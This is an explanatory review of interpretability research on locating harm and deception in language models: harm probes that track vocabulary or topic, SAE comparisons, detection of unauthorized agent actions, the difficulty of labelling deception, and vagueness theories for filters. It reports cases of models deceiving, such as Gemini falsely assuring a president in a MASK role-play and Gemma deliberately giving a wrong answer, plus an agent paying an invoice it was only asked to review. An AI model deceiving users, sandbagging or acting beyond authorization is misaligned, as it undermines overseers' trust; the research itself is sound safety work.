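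But this measure can equal one even if every kind has its own direction. Suppose each of the 55 directions combines a shared part of length 5 with a part of length 1 specific to that kind, and that the shared part and the 55 specific parts are all at right angles to one another. The directions span 55 dimensions, but one dimension accounts for about 96% of their squared length.

The shared part also may not be harm. Shah and colleagues trained each probe on only ten prompts about one kind of harm and ten from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Any general difference between the two collections, such as their style, could appear in all 55 directions. The probes were 90% accurate on held-out examples from the same collections but only 65% on other datasets. The word "terrorism" strongly activated the weapons probe, but "the" and "Halifax" activated it more.

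Steering along the main direction nearly eliminated harmful answers on a standard test, with a minor loss of general ability. The direction therefore affects behaviour, but the test measured only whether answers were safe, so a refusal could score as well as a helpful answer. Removing the direction had much less effect, raising the share of safe answers from 89% to 91%.

Maruyama and Pace used far more data to study seven kinds of harm in Olmo 3 7B, with 1,000 harmful prompts per kind for training. They also followed the seven directions through 39 stages of the model's training, and the directions never merged into one. Violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and offences involving drugs or weapons had fairly similar directions. Privacy violations were the furthest from the rest, with hate speech and discrimination in between.

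Some of this structure was present before training, when the network's weights were random, and the AUROC was already close to the maximum. An untrained network can't understand harm, but its activations differ from word to word, so a probe can learn which words are common in harmful prompts. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, the AUROC in early stages fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy.

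They also tested the directions on harmful prompts paired with harmless ones of the same grammatical form. On these pairs, the random network scored near chance, and the AUROC rose with training. So Olmo seems to learn something about harm beyond vocabulary, although the original test couldn't show it.

The datasets determined the number of kinds of harm in these studies. The list of 55 includes tax planning, which is often legal. Harm lacks stable units, so there may be no definite number of kinds for a model to represent, just as there is no definite number of harms in a burglary. It is more useful to ask whether a direction learned from one kind of harm detects another. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between kinds than refusal directions did. This is plausible because a scam and a threat cause harm in different ways, but a model can refuse both in the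 same words.

The direction also depends on how researchers extract it. Llorente-Saguer compared two methods at the same layer of four chat models. One used the activation at the last token, and the other took each entry's highest value across the tokens of the prompt. The resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.29. They differ considerably but are still related, since random directions in these models would typically have a cosine of only 0.02 to 0.03. Each direction separated harmful from harmless prompts well even when applied to activations extracted by the other method. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction suited to one way of reading the activations, and that this direction may not be the feature the model uses.

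### Words and sentence forms

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that probes learn surface features. They trained probes on models from three families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets used in training, but often failed completely on other datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B was 99.4% accurate on data like its training data but detected only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench, two widely used collections.

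A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original datasets, so a probe's high accuracy on them is weak evidence that it has found anything beyond vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while preserving their grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o also paraphrased these harmless versions to change their form. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench prompts that the probes classified correctly.

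| Model | Harmful original | Harmless, same form | Harmless, new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged at least 73% of the harmless prompts that kept the original form. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

These probes mostly detected vocabulary and sentence form rather than harm. The models may still represent harm, since training Kale and Vishwanath's probes for hidden instructions on better data fixed most of a similar problem.

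Llorente-Saguer's directions did much better on new datasets. A direction fitted with AdvBench had an average AUROC of at least 0.96 on two other collections of harmful prompts, even when the harmless prompts came from XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts resemble harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation because every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost none of the Alpaca prompts do. Punctuation alone could distinguish the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

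The two papers also used different measures. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, while Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with a cutoff learned from the training data. If every prompt in a new dataset scores lower than the training prompts did, a probe can rank the new prompts perfectly and still classify all the harmful ones as harmless.

Classifiers can also become worse at ranking malicious prompts above benign ones when tested on unfamiliar datasets. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites an earlier study by Fomin in which the AUROC of malicious-prompt classifiers was 0.08 to 0.16 lower on datasets left out of training. David and Fomin repeatedly left one of 13 benchmarks out of training and tested whether adding an instruction after the user's message would help. On Llama 3.1 8B, asking the model to classify the message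 as malicious or benign raised the AUROC by 0.038. Asking it to choose between "A" and "B", without saying what the letters meant, raised it by 0.036.

So most of the gain can't have come from telling the model what to look for. Asking the model for any classification may cause it to gather the relevant information where the probe reads it. Naming the classes did help the probe catch more malicious prompts at a low false-alarm rate. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe reads harmfulness itself.

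### Same topic, different request

Harm is associated with topic as well as vocabulary. Requests to spread a computer virus and to analyse one share a topic, and a probe could learn the topic without learning which request is dangerous. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with 450 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair had the same topic and a similar form, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each by hand.

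Schwarz trained probes on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts for five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on similar prompts, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 matched pairs. With their original cutoffs, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in these pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones, including 69 of 70 for Llama.

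Within a pair, though, the harmful request usually scored higher (83% to 93% of the time). To see how both results can be true, suppose two requests about explosives score 9 and 8, and two about fraud score 5 and 4, with the harmful request higher in each pair. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any cutoff that catches the harmful fraud request also blocks the legitimate explosives request. The score depends mainly on the topic and less on what the user wants done.

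Probes trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models that Schwarz tried. The activations therefore contained the relevant information, but probes trained on ordinary data hadn't learned to use it. Classifiers that used only the words of the request also did worse on the matched pairs, so the problem isn't specific to activations.

Schwarz's main probes may also understate what the models represent. Like one of Llorente-Saguer's methods, they took the highest value of each activation entry across tokens, which discards where those values occurred. That could matter when harm depends on how the parts of a request fit together.

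### High stakes without borderline cases

Labels can reflect a policy as well as a topic. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes for detecting text that suggests an interaction could lead to significant harm. An angry message about safety failures on a construction site counts, but one about where to have dinner doesn't. High stakes are not the same as harm, since a doctor's correct advice about a dangerous drug is high-stakes but beneficial.

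McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write the training texts and rate their stakes from 1 to 10. They discarded texts rated 4 to 7, texts GPT-4o could not rate confidently, and texts in which words like "trivial" revealed the stakes. They also removed ambiguous and uncertain cases from the evaluation datasets.

The best probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. On the test datasets, probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, while using about a millionth of the computation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

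These results don't show how the probes handle vagueness, because the borderline texts, those rated 4 to 7, were discarded. If the probes track stakes by degree, these texts should get intermediate scores. If the probes have learned only to separate two groups of clear examples, the scores could be scattered. Researchers could check this by running the probes on the discarded texts.

The probe learned how GPT-4o labels high stakes, and those labels largely agreed with the researchers' own on a sample. Adding 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, either because the wording differed between settings or because GPT-4o labelled high stakes differently in them.

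The best probes combined information from every token, while those that used only the last token did worst. A probe that used the highest-scoring token did well mainly on medical dialogues, where single words may reveal the stakes. Taking the highest score assumes that a text is as serious as its most alarming word. Averaging the scores is better suited to a property spread throughout the text, such as mood.

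Developers have a practical interest in locating harm accurately inside models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have turned probes from diagnostic tools into active safety monitors.

### SAEs against probes on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could match a simple probe at finding harmful intent in user prompts. They used Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training examples. They labelled a request harmful even if the model complied with it, so the labels did not depend on whether the model refused.

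The researchers made the task harder by disguising some harmful requests and putting others inside harmless ones, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains. The final test used different datasets, different kinds of disguise and different kinds of harmless task, such as repeating a text in capitals.

The simple probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. A single SAE latent couldn't even fit the training data. Combinations of about five to twenty latents nearly matched the probe on familiar data but were clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

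The SAEs had also lost some of the relevant information. A probe that Smith and colleagues trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation had an AUROC about 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar data, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly reports that, across many datasets, adding SAEs to simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

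The SAE did help to clean the data. One of its best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. The researchers corrected this before the final comparison, and the correction helped the simple probe too.

The word-counting prompts show that a probe can do more than spot dangerous vocabulary. But a probe could classify them correctly without detecting a complicated combination, by adding points for dangerous content and subtracting points for a task that merely handles the text. That method fails in the bleach and descaler example, where the danger depends on combining the two.

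Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may be "fuzzily defined" and depend on the values of whoever labels it. If so, they find it surprising that the simple probe worked so well on new datasets. One explanation is that a vague concept can still have many clear cases. If the datasets consist mostly of clearly harmful requests, labellers could agree on nearly all of them even if they would disagree about a mild insult.

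In a discussion of the results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not have performed best. In his view, the experiment tested the claim that a classifier works better on new data when it uses only a few understandable concepts, which could be false however good the SAE was. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which SAE latents to use or exclude, based on what the latents mean.

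Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have found the model's own concept, "schmarmful intent", which almost always agrees with the labels. The comparison would count the few differences as errors, even though the model's concept is what interpretability researchers are looking for. The commenter proposed testing whether the SAE could predict the model's refusals. But Zhao and colleagues' results show that refusing a request is different from judging it harmful, so it might be better to ask the model whether a request could cause harm and test whether the SAE predicts its answers.

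One of the researchers replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so the gap counts against sparse autoencoders (SAEs) whether they are badly trained or the model has no such concept.

### Harm in the combination

A single direction can detect harm that shows in the wording but fail to detect harm that comes from how harmless parts combine. Husieva and Alvarez found some evidence of this in conversations where the harm emerges over several messages. Directions learned from different styles of conversation had low to moderate cosine similarities, and each usually worked best on the style it came from. Putting the whole conversation into one message also generally made harm harder to detect inside the model, so the model seems to use the conversation's structure as well as its content.

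Husieva and Alvarez offer a simpler explanation for why probes detect harm more easily as a conversation goes on. The later messages may be more explicit. If so, the probes may work best once the harm is no longer spread across the conversation.

In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) ran a more direct test with AI agents that use software tools. An agent asked only to review an invoice might pay it instead. The amount and recipient could be right, and no message would look harmful, but the user didn't authorize the payment.

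The researchers compared pairs of records with identical messages and final actions. The records in each pair differed only in the description of the tool the agent used. One description lacked some information, which made the action unsafe. Three guard models, which other developers had trained to flag unsafe text, did no better than chance at telling which record was unsafe.

Yet the information was present inside them. A direction learned from other pairs identified the unsafe record up to 94% of the time in the guard models and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When Jiao and Anderson made the same change to the description of a tool that the agent didn't use, accuracy fell to near chance. So the direction depended on the relation between the description and the action, and wasn't simply detecting a shortened description.

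This direction was nearly at right angles to the one for openly harmful content, and each was worse at detecting the other kind of harm than its own. Unstable estimates can't explain the difference between the directions. When the researchers split the pairs for one kind of harm in half and learned a direction from each half, the cosine between those two directions reached 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama.

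The experiment is good evidence that models can represent a non-local property in a form a simple probe can detect. But it may have located a mismatch between an action and its instructions rather than harm itself. In all the pairs, the danger came from missing information about a tool, which is a much narrower problem than an unauthorized payment.

The ability also transferred poorly to benchmarks left out of training. Jiao and Anderson trained probes on six benchmarks and scored them from 0 to 100 on a measure that gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight. The simple probe on Qwen3 4B averaged 80.7 when trained on examples from every benchmark, and 62.6 when the one being tested was left out. On the benchmark that supplied the tool pairs, the score fell from 77.5 to 41.7.

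None of these studies tests the hardest case, in which each step is harmless and only the combination is harmful. Such a test would include every combination, so that each step appeared equally often in harmful and harmless texts. In the drain example, bleach and descaler would each appear as often in safe pairs as in dangerous ones. Researchers would train a probe on some sets of steps and test it on others. Success would be strong evidence that the network had computed the danger from the combination, because no single step would predict it.

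Probes are limited in a different way when harm depends on the circumstances of use. Schwarz's pairs include only circumstances that the text mentions, and a user can falsely claim to be authorized. If a hired security tester and an intruder send a model exactly the same text, the model computes the same activations for both, so any probe must give them the same score. At best, the score could reflect how often people who send such a message intend harm.

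## If a concept is not found, was it missed or is it absent?

Suppose researchers search a model for a concept and find nothing, even though the model behaves as if it had the concept. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The tool's assumptions exclude the concept. A search for straight directions, for example, can miss a concept that lies along a curve.
- The labels are bad, so the probe learns something else, as some harm probes learned vocabulary.
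- The model spreads the concept over many components, and each carries too little of it to notice.
- The model represents the concept nowhere, and its behaviour comes about in some other way.

When a search fails to find a concept, a better search could find it only if the model represents it somewhere. Whether the concept was missed or is absent matters most for deception, because a strategically deceptive model would also try to look honest, so people couldn't judge it by its behaviour alone.

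### Behaviour without a representation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a spreadsheet cell can stand for a price. It does so tacitly if it reliably acts in the right way without any such part.

Dennett argued that not all knowledge can be explicitly represented. A chess player who consults a mental copy of the rule for moving knights must also know how to apply it. If that took a second rule, applying the second would take a third, and so on without end. At some point the player must be able to apply a rule without consulting another.

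AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Researchers can sometimes read from the network that one position is better than another. But AlphaZero may also prefer a move because the positions reached many moves later were better on average. A variable records the chosen move, but the program may not represent the reason for it anywhere.

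A pattern across many decisions can also be tacit. In a discovered attack, a chess player moves one piece out of the way so that a piece behind it can attack. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a chess program could use this tactic so often that opponents learn to expect it, even though its search finds each instance separately. Someone who looked for a "discovered attack" component in such a program would not find one, because none would exist. The researchers doubt that language models work in exactly this way, but suggest that a model reasoning in activations instead of words might do something similar.

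They also describe a more extreme case, in which a model is only a giant table of stored answers. Some of the answers could be lies, but the table's entries would have no common pattern for a probe to learn. No real model could work entirely like this, since a table of everything GPT-3 could say would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A model could still handle some situations with stored responses.

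Tacit representation is different from non-locality. Checkmate is non-local, but a chess program can have a variable for it. A discovered attack is as well defined as checkmate, yet a program may represent it only tacitly, with no variable for it. Clear boundaries are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a concept to have an explicit representation. There is good evidence of an explicit representation of harm in single requests, because Zhao and colleagues changed models' judgements of harm by steering along one direction.

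### Does deception have a mechanism of its own?

Strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. Calling a model deceptive is therefore a claim about its beliefs and intentions, while interpretability tools describe its activations and computations. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) argues that a detector has to connect these two kinds of description, and that many research plans assume the simplest connection, in which each intention matches one internal variable. Refusal comes close to this one-to-one match, since steering along one direction can make a model refuse.

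Deception could consist of several simpler states, such as a belief about what the user knows and an expectation of getting away with a lie, each with its own mechanism. A model could also have several mechanisms for the same kind of deception and use different ones depending on how a question is phrased. Or deception could emerge from the computation as a whole and have no description shorter than that computation. A researcher looking for the deception component would then be making the same mistake as the visitor in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example, who has seen all the parts of a campus and then asks where the university is.

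Angelou and Smith propose studying the abilities that deception requires, such as modelling what a user believes. Models use these abilities often, so researchers could train classifiers for them without waiting for a model to scheme.

In the comments on the post, one reader worried that this meant rejecting useful results because they were imperfect. Several papers report that interpretability tools can sometimes detect when a model's output contradicts what it represents as true. Even learning that a state depends on one half of the network and not the other would be progress. Smith replied that some intentions may well match a simple mechanism, but that it is a mistake to assume they all do.

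The same reader suggested detecting lies instead. If a model's factual beliefs have simple internal counterparts, a detector could compare those beliefs with the model's output, and catching every lie would also catch every strategic deception. Smith doubted both steps. A model may store the fact that Paris is the capital of France in a form that researchers can find, but that doesn't mean it stores a judgement such as "this safeguard is adequate" in the same way. People can also mislead without lying, either by saying whatever the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true, or by carefully selecting which truths to mention.

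Another reader expected partial detectors to be very useful even if nobody solved the general problem. Smith conceded that the post might be overconfident, and that a probe trained on a particular undesirable behaviour might not need a general theory. This seems right. A deception probe could work without one, but failing to find a direction for deception would still be poor evidence that a model is honest.

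### Concepts, beliefs and goals

Finding the concept of deception in a model wouldn't show that the model is deceiving anyone, because it would also need that concept to summarize a novel about a con artist. Chalmers notes that a model can also be sycophantic when the concept of sycophancy isn't active, or even when the model lacks the concept. An SAE latent that is active whenever a model flatters the user might therefore track the model's habit of flattery rather than the concept of sycophancy.

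Deception depends on propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. A car dealer who hides a fault in the brakes believes that they are faulty and wants the buyer to believe that they are sound. An honest dealer who warns the buyer uses the same concepts, so a list of active concepts might not distinguish the two dealers. Chalmers makes the same point about danger, arguing that a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

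Chalmers calls the search for attitudes such as beliefs and goals in AI systems propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's most important attitudes as they change. In a game of chess, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win.

Researchers have made some progress on detecting beliefs. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to detect which name the model had linked to which country. Together, the probes could recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals, because researchers would first need independent information about what a model's goals are.

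A belief can also be inactive. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep. In a neural network, such beliefs would be stored in the weights, which are the numbers learned during training, rather than in the activations for a particular text. A search through activations can miss these beliefs if none of the texts makes the network use them.

### Who can label a lie?

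To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that nobody has such examples yet. People who label texts for harm can read the whole text, even if they disagree about where to draw the line, but a label for deception depends on what the model believes and wants, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal.

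It is hard to tell strategic deception from a learned habit. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, but a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If developers train a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice, it is probably more like the dog. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the user seems to believe and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

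Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a concept was missed or is absent. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the president asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, contradicting facts in the prompt, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been playing a part rather than deceiving anyone, like an actor who speaks false lines on stage.

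A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini was very hard to talk out of it, so its claim to be Qwen may be an honest mistake. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly.

In another test, a user asks a question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so on purpose. A dataset that treated every wrong answer as deception would count these replies as deceptive, even though Gemma had told the user about the wrong answer.

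Researchers can instead label deception using a model's written reasoning, which sometimes states an intention to deceive. But this method labels all unstated deception as honest, and it will miss more if future models can plan a deception without writing out their reasoning. Training a false belief into a model doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because researchers still have to check whether the model holds that belief.

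None of this shows that deception probes fail. A probe trained on simple lies might also detect strategic ones, but nobody can currently test that. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda are more hopeful about AI agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements.

### Control tasks

Researchers can also conclude that a model represents a concept when it doesn't. A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labels from activations that distinguish one word from another, even if the model doesn't represent what the labels mean.

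In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorization. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog", for instance, had the same label every time it appeared, and trained the probes again. Because the labels were random, ELMo would not have learned to represent them, and a probe could learn them only by memorizing which word had which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

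| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the small neural network did almost as well on the nonsense labels, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to hold a property. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

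Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that control tasks are unlike real language because they always give a word the same label, whereas "run" in English can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. This accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced a trained model with a random one, so it also depends on how easily the activations reveal which word is which. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as a way to check probes.

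A control task for harm would reveal whether a probe had memorized its labels, but not whether it relied on a misleading pattern in the data. A probe that detects only alarming vocabulary could still have high selectivity, because it could do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. The method also needs items that recur with the same random label, as words do. Harm has no natural unit of this kind, so researchers would have to choose one, such as the topic of a request.

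### A map that fits any network

Evidence from interventions can also mislead if the method is flexible enough, even though it shows that a change inside the network alters its behaviour. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. If the map is right, changing an activation should have the same effect as changing the matching variable.

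One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records whether the person named second in the introduction is the giver or the recipient. Here that person, Kristi, is the giver, so replacing the variable's value with one from a sentence where the second person is the recipient should change the answer to "Kristi". The score is how often the network's output changes, or stays the same, as the algorithm predicts.

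Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Such a map can treat each activation as a special case, which the researchers compare to extreme overfitting. The proof makes fairly mild assumptions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input and that every output can be reached from every layer.

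In their experiments, flexible maps reached a perfect score even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all, because the maps had learned to produce the right answers themselves. Maps restricted to straight directions came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model, and during training their scores followed the model's ability more closely than the flexible maps' scores did. Even these restricted maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have partly learned the task.

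A tool that allows only straight directions could miss a concept that lies along a curve, but a tool that allows every shape could find that concept in any network, even one that hadn't learned it. Testing on new material helps catch the second error. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names it hadn't seen in training, it scored poorly. Another useful check is to run the method on a random network, because if it finds harm there, it hasn't found anything the model learned. The theorem is less of a concern for steering along a single fixed direction, because a method that simple has little capacity to supply the answer itself.

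### Erasing a concept

If a model stores several copies of a concept, changing one may have little effect. Concept erasure tests for this by removing information about the concept and checking what the model can no longer do.

The best-known method, LEACE, makes the smallest change to the activations, on average, that prevents any linear probe from predicting the concept better than a constant guess. For a yes-or-no concept, it does this by making the average activation the same for both groups. Take the imaginary two-number network from earlier, with (0.6, 0.8) as its direction for harm. Suppose that half of the examples are harmful, with an average activation of (3, 4), and that the harmless examples average (0, 0). The harmful average lies 5 along the harm direction and the harmless one 0, so the overall average is 2.5. If activations vary equally in all directions, LEACE moves every activation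 along the harm direction until it lies at 2.5:

(3, 4) becomes (1.5, 2), and (4, −3) becomes (5.5, −1)

Differences at right angles to the harm direction remain. When activations vary more in some directions than in others, LEACE rescales them first.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept. An older method, INLP, often had to delete several dozen dimensions. So a concept that takes INLP dozens of deletions to remove doesn't necessarily occupy dozens of dimensions.

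After a concept is erased at one layer, a network can also rebuild it in later layers from whatever remains. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) therefore applies its erasure method to every layer in turn, starting with the first, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Scrubbing information about parts of speech from one language model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73. Erasing random directions instead left the error at 0.69, so the increase wasn't simply a result of erasing directions. Comparing the effects of erasing a concept at one layer and scrubbing it from all of them gives a rough idea of how widely it is spread through the model.

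LEACE can miss a concept that depends on a combination of values. In the drain example, we can write each flatmate's choice as 0 for bleach or 1 for descaler. The dangerous pairs are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the safe pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE would change nothing, even though checking whether the two numbers differ identifies the danger every time. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE.

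Even a linear probe can partly separate two groups of texts after erasure has made their average scores equal. Suppose three harmless texts score 0, 0 and 3 on a probe after erasure, and three harmful ones all score 1. Both groups average 1, but the harmful text scores higher in two-thirds of the harmful-harmless pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

Other methods remove non-linear as well as linear traces of a concept. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes a concept harder to recover when it preserves fewer dimensions. But removing more dimensions is also more likely to remove other information, which makes a change in the model's behaviour weaker evidence about the concept. All these methods also need labels. If the labels for harm mostly track the topic of weapons, erasure will remove information about weapons.

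### Comparing the evidence

Decoding, erasure and steering have different weaknesses, so together they can help distinguish the four explanations. The table below assumes that the model behaves as if it had the concept in many new situations. If it doesn't, it may lack the concept. The table also assumes that researchers have repeated each test on a random network, or with random labels or directions.

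The evidence for a tacit representation is the weakest, because it consists entirely of failures to find the concept, and a better tool could overturn it. Researchers should therefore accept that explanation only after ruling out the others. They can't yet rule those out for deception, because they lack reliable labels.

| Explanation | Decoding | Erasure | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool excludes the concept | A linear probe fails, but a slightly more flexible one works on new kinds of example | Linear erasure has little effect | A straight direction fails, but moving along a curve works |
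| The labels are bad | Results change a lot with new labels or better-matched examples | The model loses something else, such as a topic | Something else changes, such as the tone |
| The model spreads the concept widely | Single components reveal little, but many together reveal the concept | Erasing it in one place has little effect, but erasing it everywhere changes behaviour | Changing one component does little, but changing several together works |
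| The representation is tacit | No probe works in new situations, even with good labels | Behaviour changes only when the model becomes worse at everything | Single decisions change, but not the general pattern |

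## Can a value without a crisp extension guide an AI system?

Even if researchers locate the concept of harm in a model in the strongest sense, a designer who wants an AI system to avoid harm must still decide how it should treat a mild insult, which is neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. The concept of harm has no crisp extension, but a content filter must either show the insult or hide it.

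### Three theories of vagueness

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, no method of inquiry could settle an absolute borderline case, such as whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall. By contrast, detectives who don't know which of two twins committed a murder could find out from a fingerprint. Borderline cases lead to a paradox. A one-day-old human is a child, and one more day never seems to end anybody's childhood. Repeating that step 36,500 times leads to the conclusion that a hundred-year-old is a child.

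Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists three of the most popular responses. The epistemic theory holds that there is a sharp but hidden line, so childhood ends on one particular day, although nobody can find out which. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks the line's position depends on how a great many speakers use the word, which makes it as hard to predict as the weather far in advance. A designer who accepted this theory would represent harm as a yes-or-no property and assign probabilities to where the line is.

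On the second theory, truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1, and "she is a child" becomes slightly less true each day. *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (2023) describes fuzzy logic, which works this way, as the dominant approach among computer scientists. The designer would store a degree of harmfulness for each case and use rules to combine degrees. In a common version, "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two, and "A or B" is as true as the truer one.

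The third theory is supervaluationism, which Chierchia applied to rice. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, illustrate this with a nineteenth-century New York court case about whether whale oil is fish oil. If the everyday and scientific senses of "fish" are both admissible, "whale oil is fish oil" is neither true nor false. The court still had to decide whether a fisherman owed $75 for the inspection of three casks. A designer using this theory would represent harm by a set of admissible boundaries, and would need a separate rule for cases that fall within some boundaries but not others.

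For example, suppose we could score how harmful a case is from 0 to 1, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 were all admissible thresholds for calling it harmful.

| Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 | On all sharpenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 0.65 | harmful | harmful | harmless | borderline |
| 0.9 | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |

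Only the middle case is borderline. Someone who believed in a hidden line, and thought each threshold equally likely to be the right one, would give this case a two-thirds probability of being harmful. On the degree theory, it might be harmful to degree 0.65. The two numbers are close, but probabilities and degrees combine differently. The statement "this case is either harmful or not harmful" has probability 1 and is true on every sharpening, but under the fuzzy rule for "or" it is true only to degree 0.65.

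The difference matters when a system has to treat related cases consistently. A slightly milder insult that scores 0.62 is also borderline. On every threshold, either the milder insult is harmless or the worse one is harmful. A filter that hid the milder insult and showed the worse one would therefore be wrong on every threshold, even though both insults are borderline. Philosophers call such links between borderline cases penumbral connections, and many regard them as essential to vagueness.

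Supervaluationism doesn't remove every sharp line, because the set of admissible thresholds has sharp limits of its own. In the example, a case at 0.69 is borderline and one at 0.71 is clearly harmful, but nothing seems to justify drawing the line exactly there. A designer can make this line matter less by using it only to decide whether a person reviews the case.

### Why not take a vote?

The middle case counts as harmful under two of the three thresholds, so the system could follow the majority. With a single scale, this means using the middle threshold, 0.6, for every case. The results are consistent, but the other two thresholds no longer affect them.

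When there are several criteria, majority verdicts can contradict each other. Suppose three policies classify a message. The first classifies it as a threat and as aimed at a real person, the second classifies it only as a threat, and the third classifies it only as aimed at a real person. Two of the three policies classify the message as a threat and two classify it as aimed at a real person, but only one classifies it as both.

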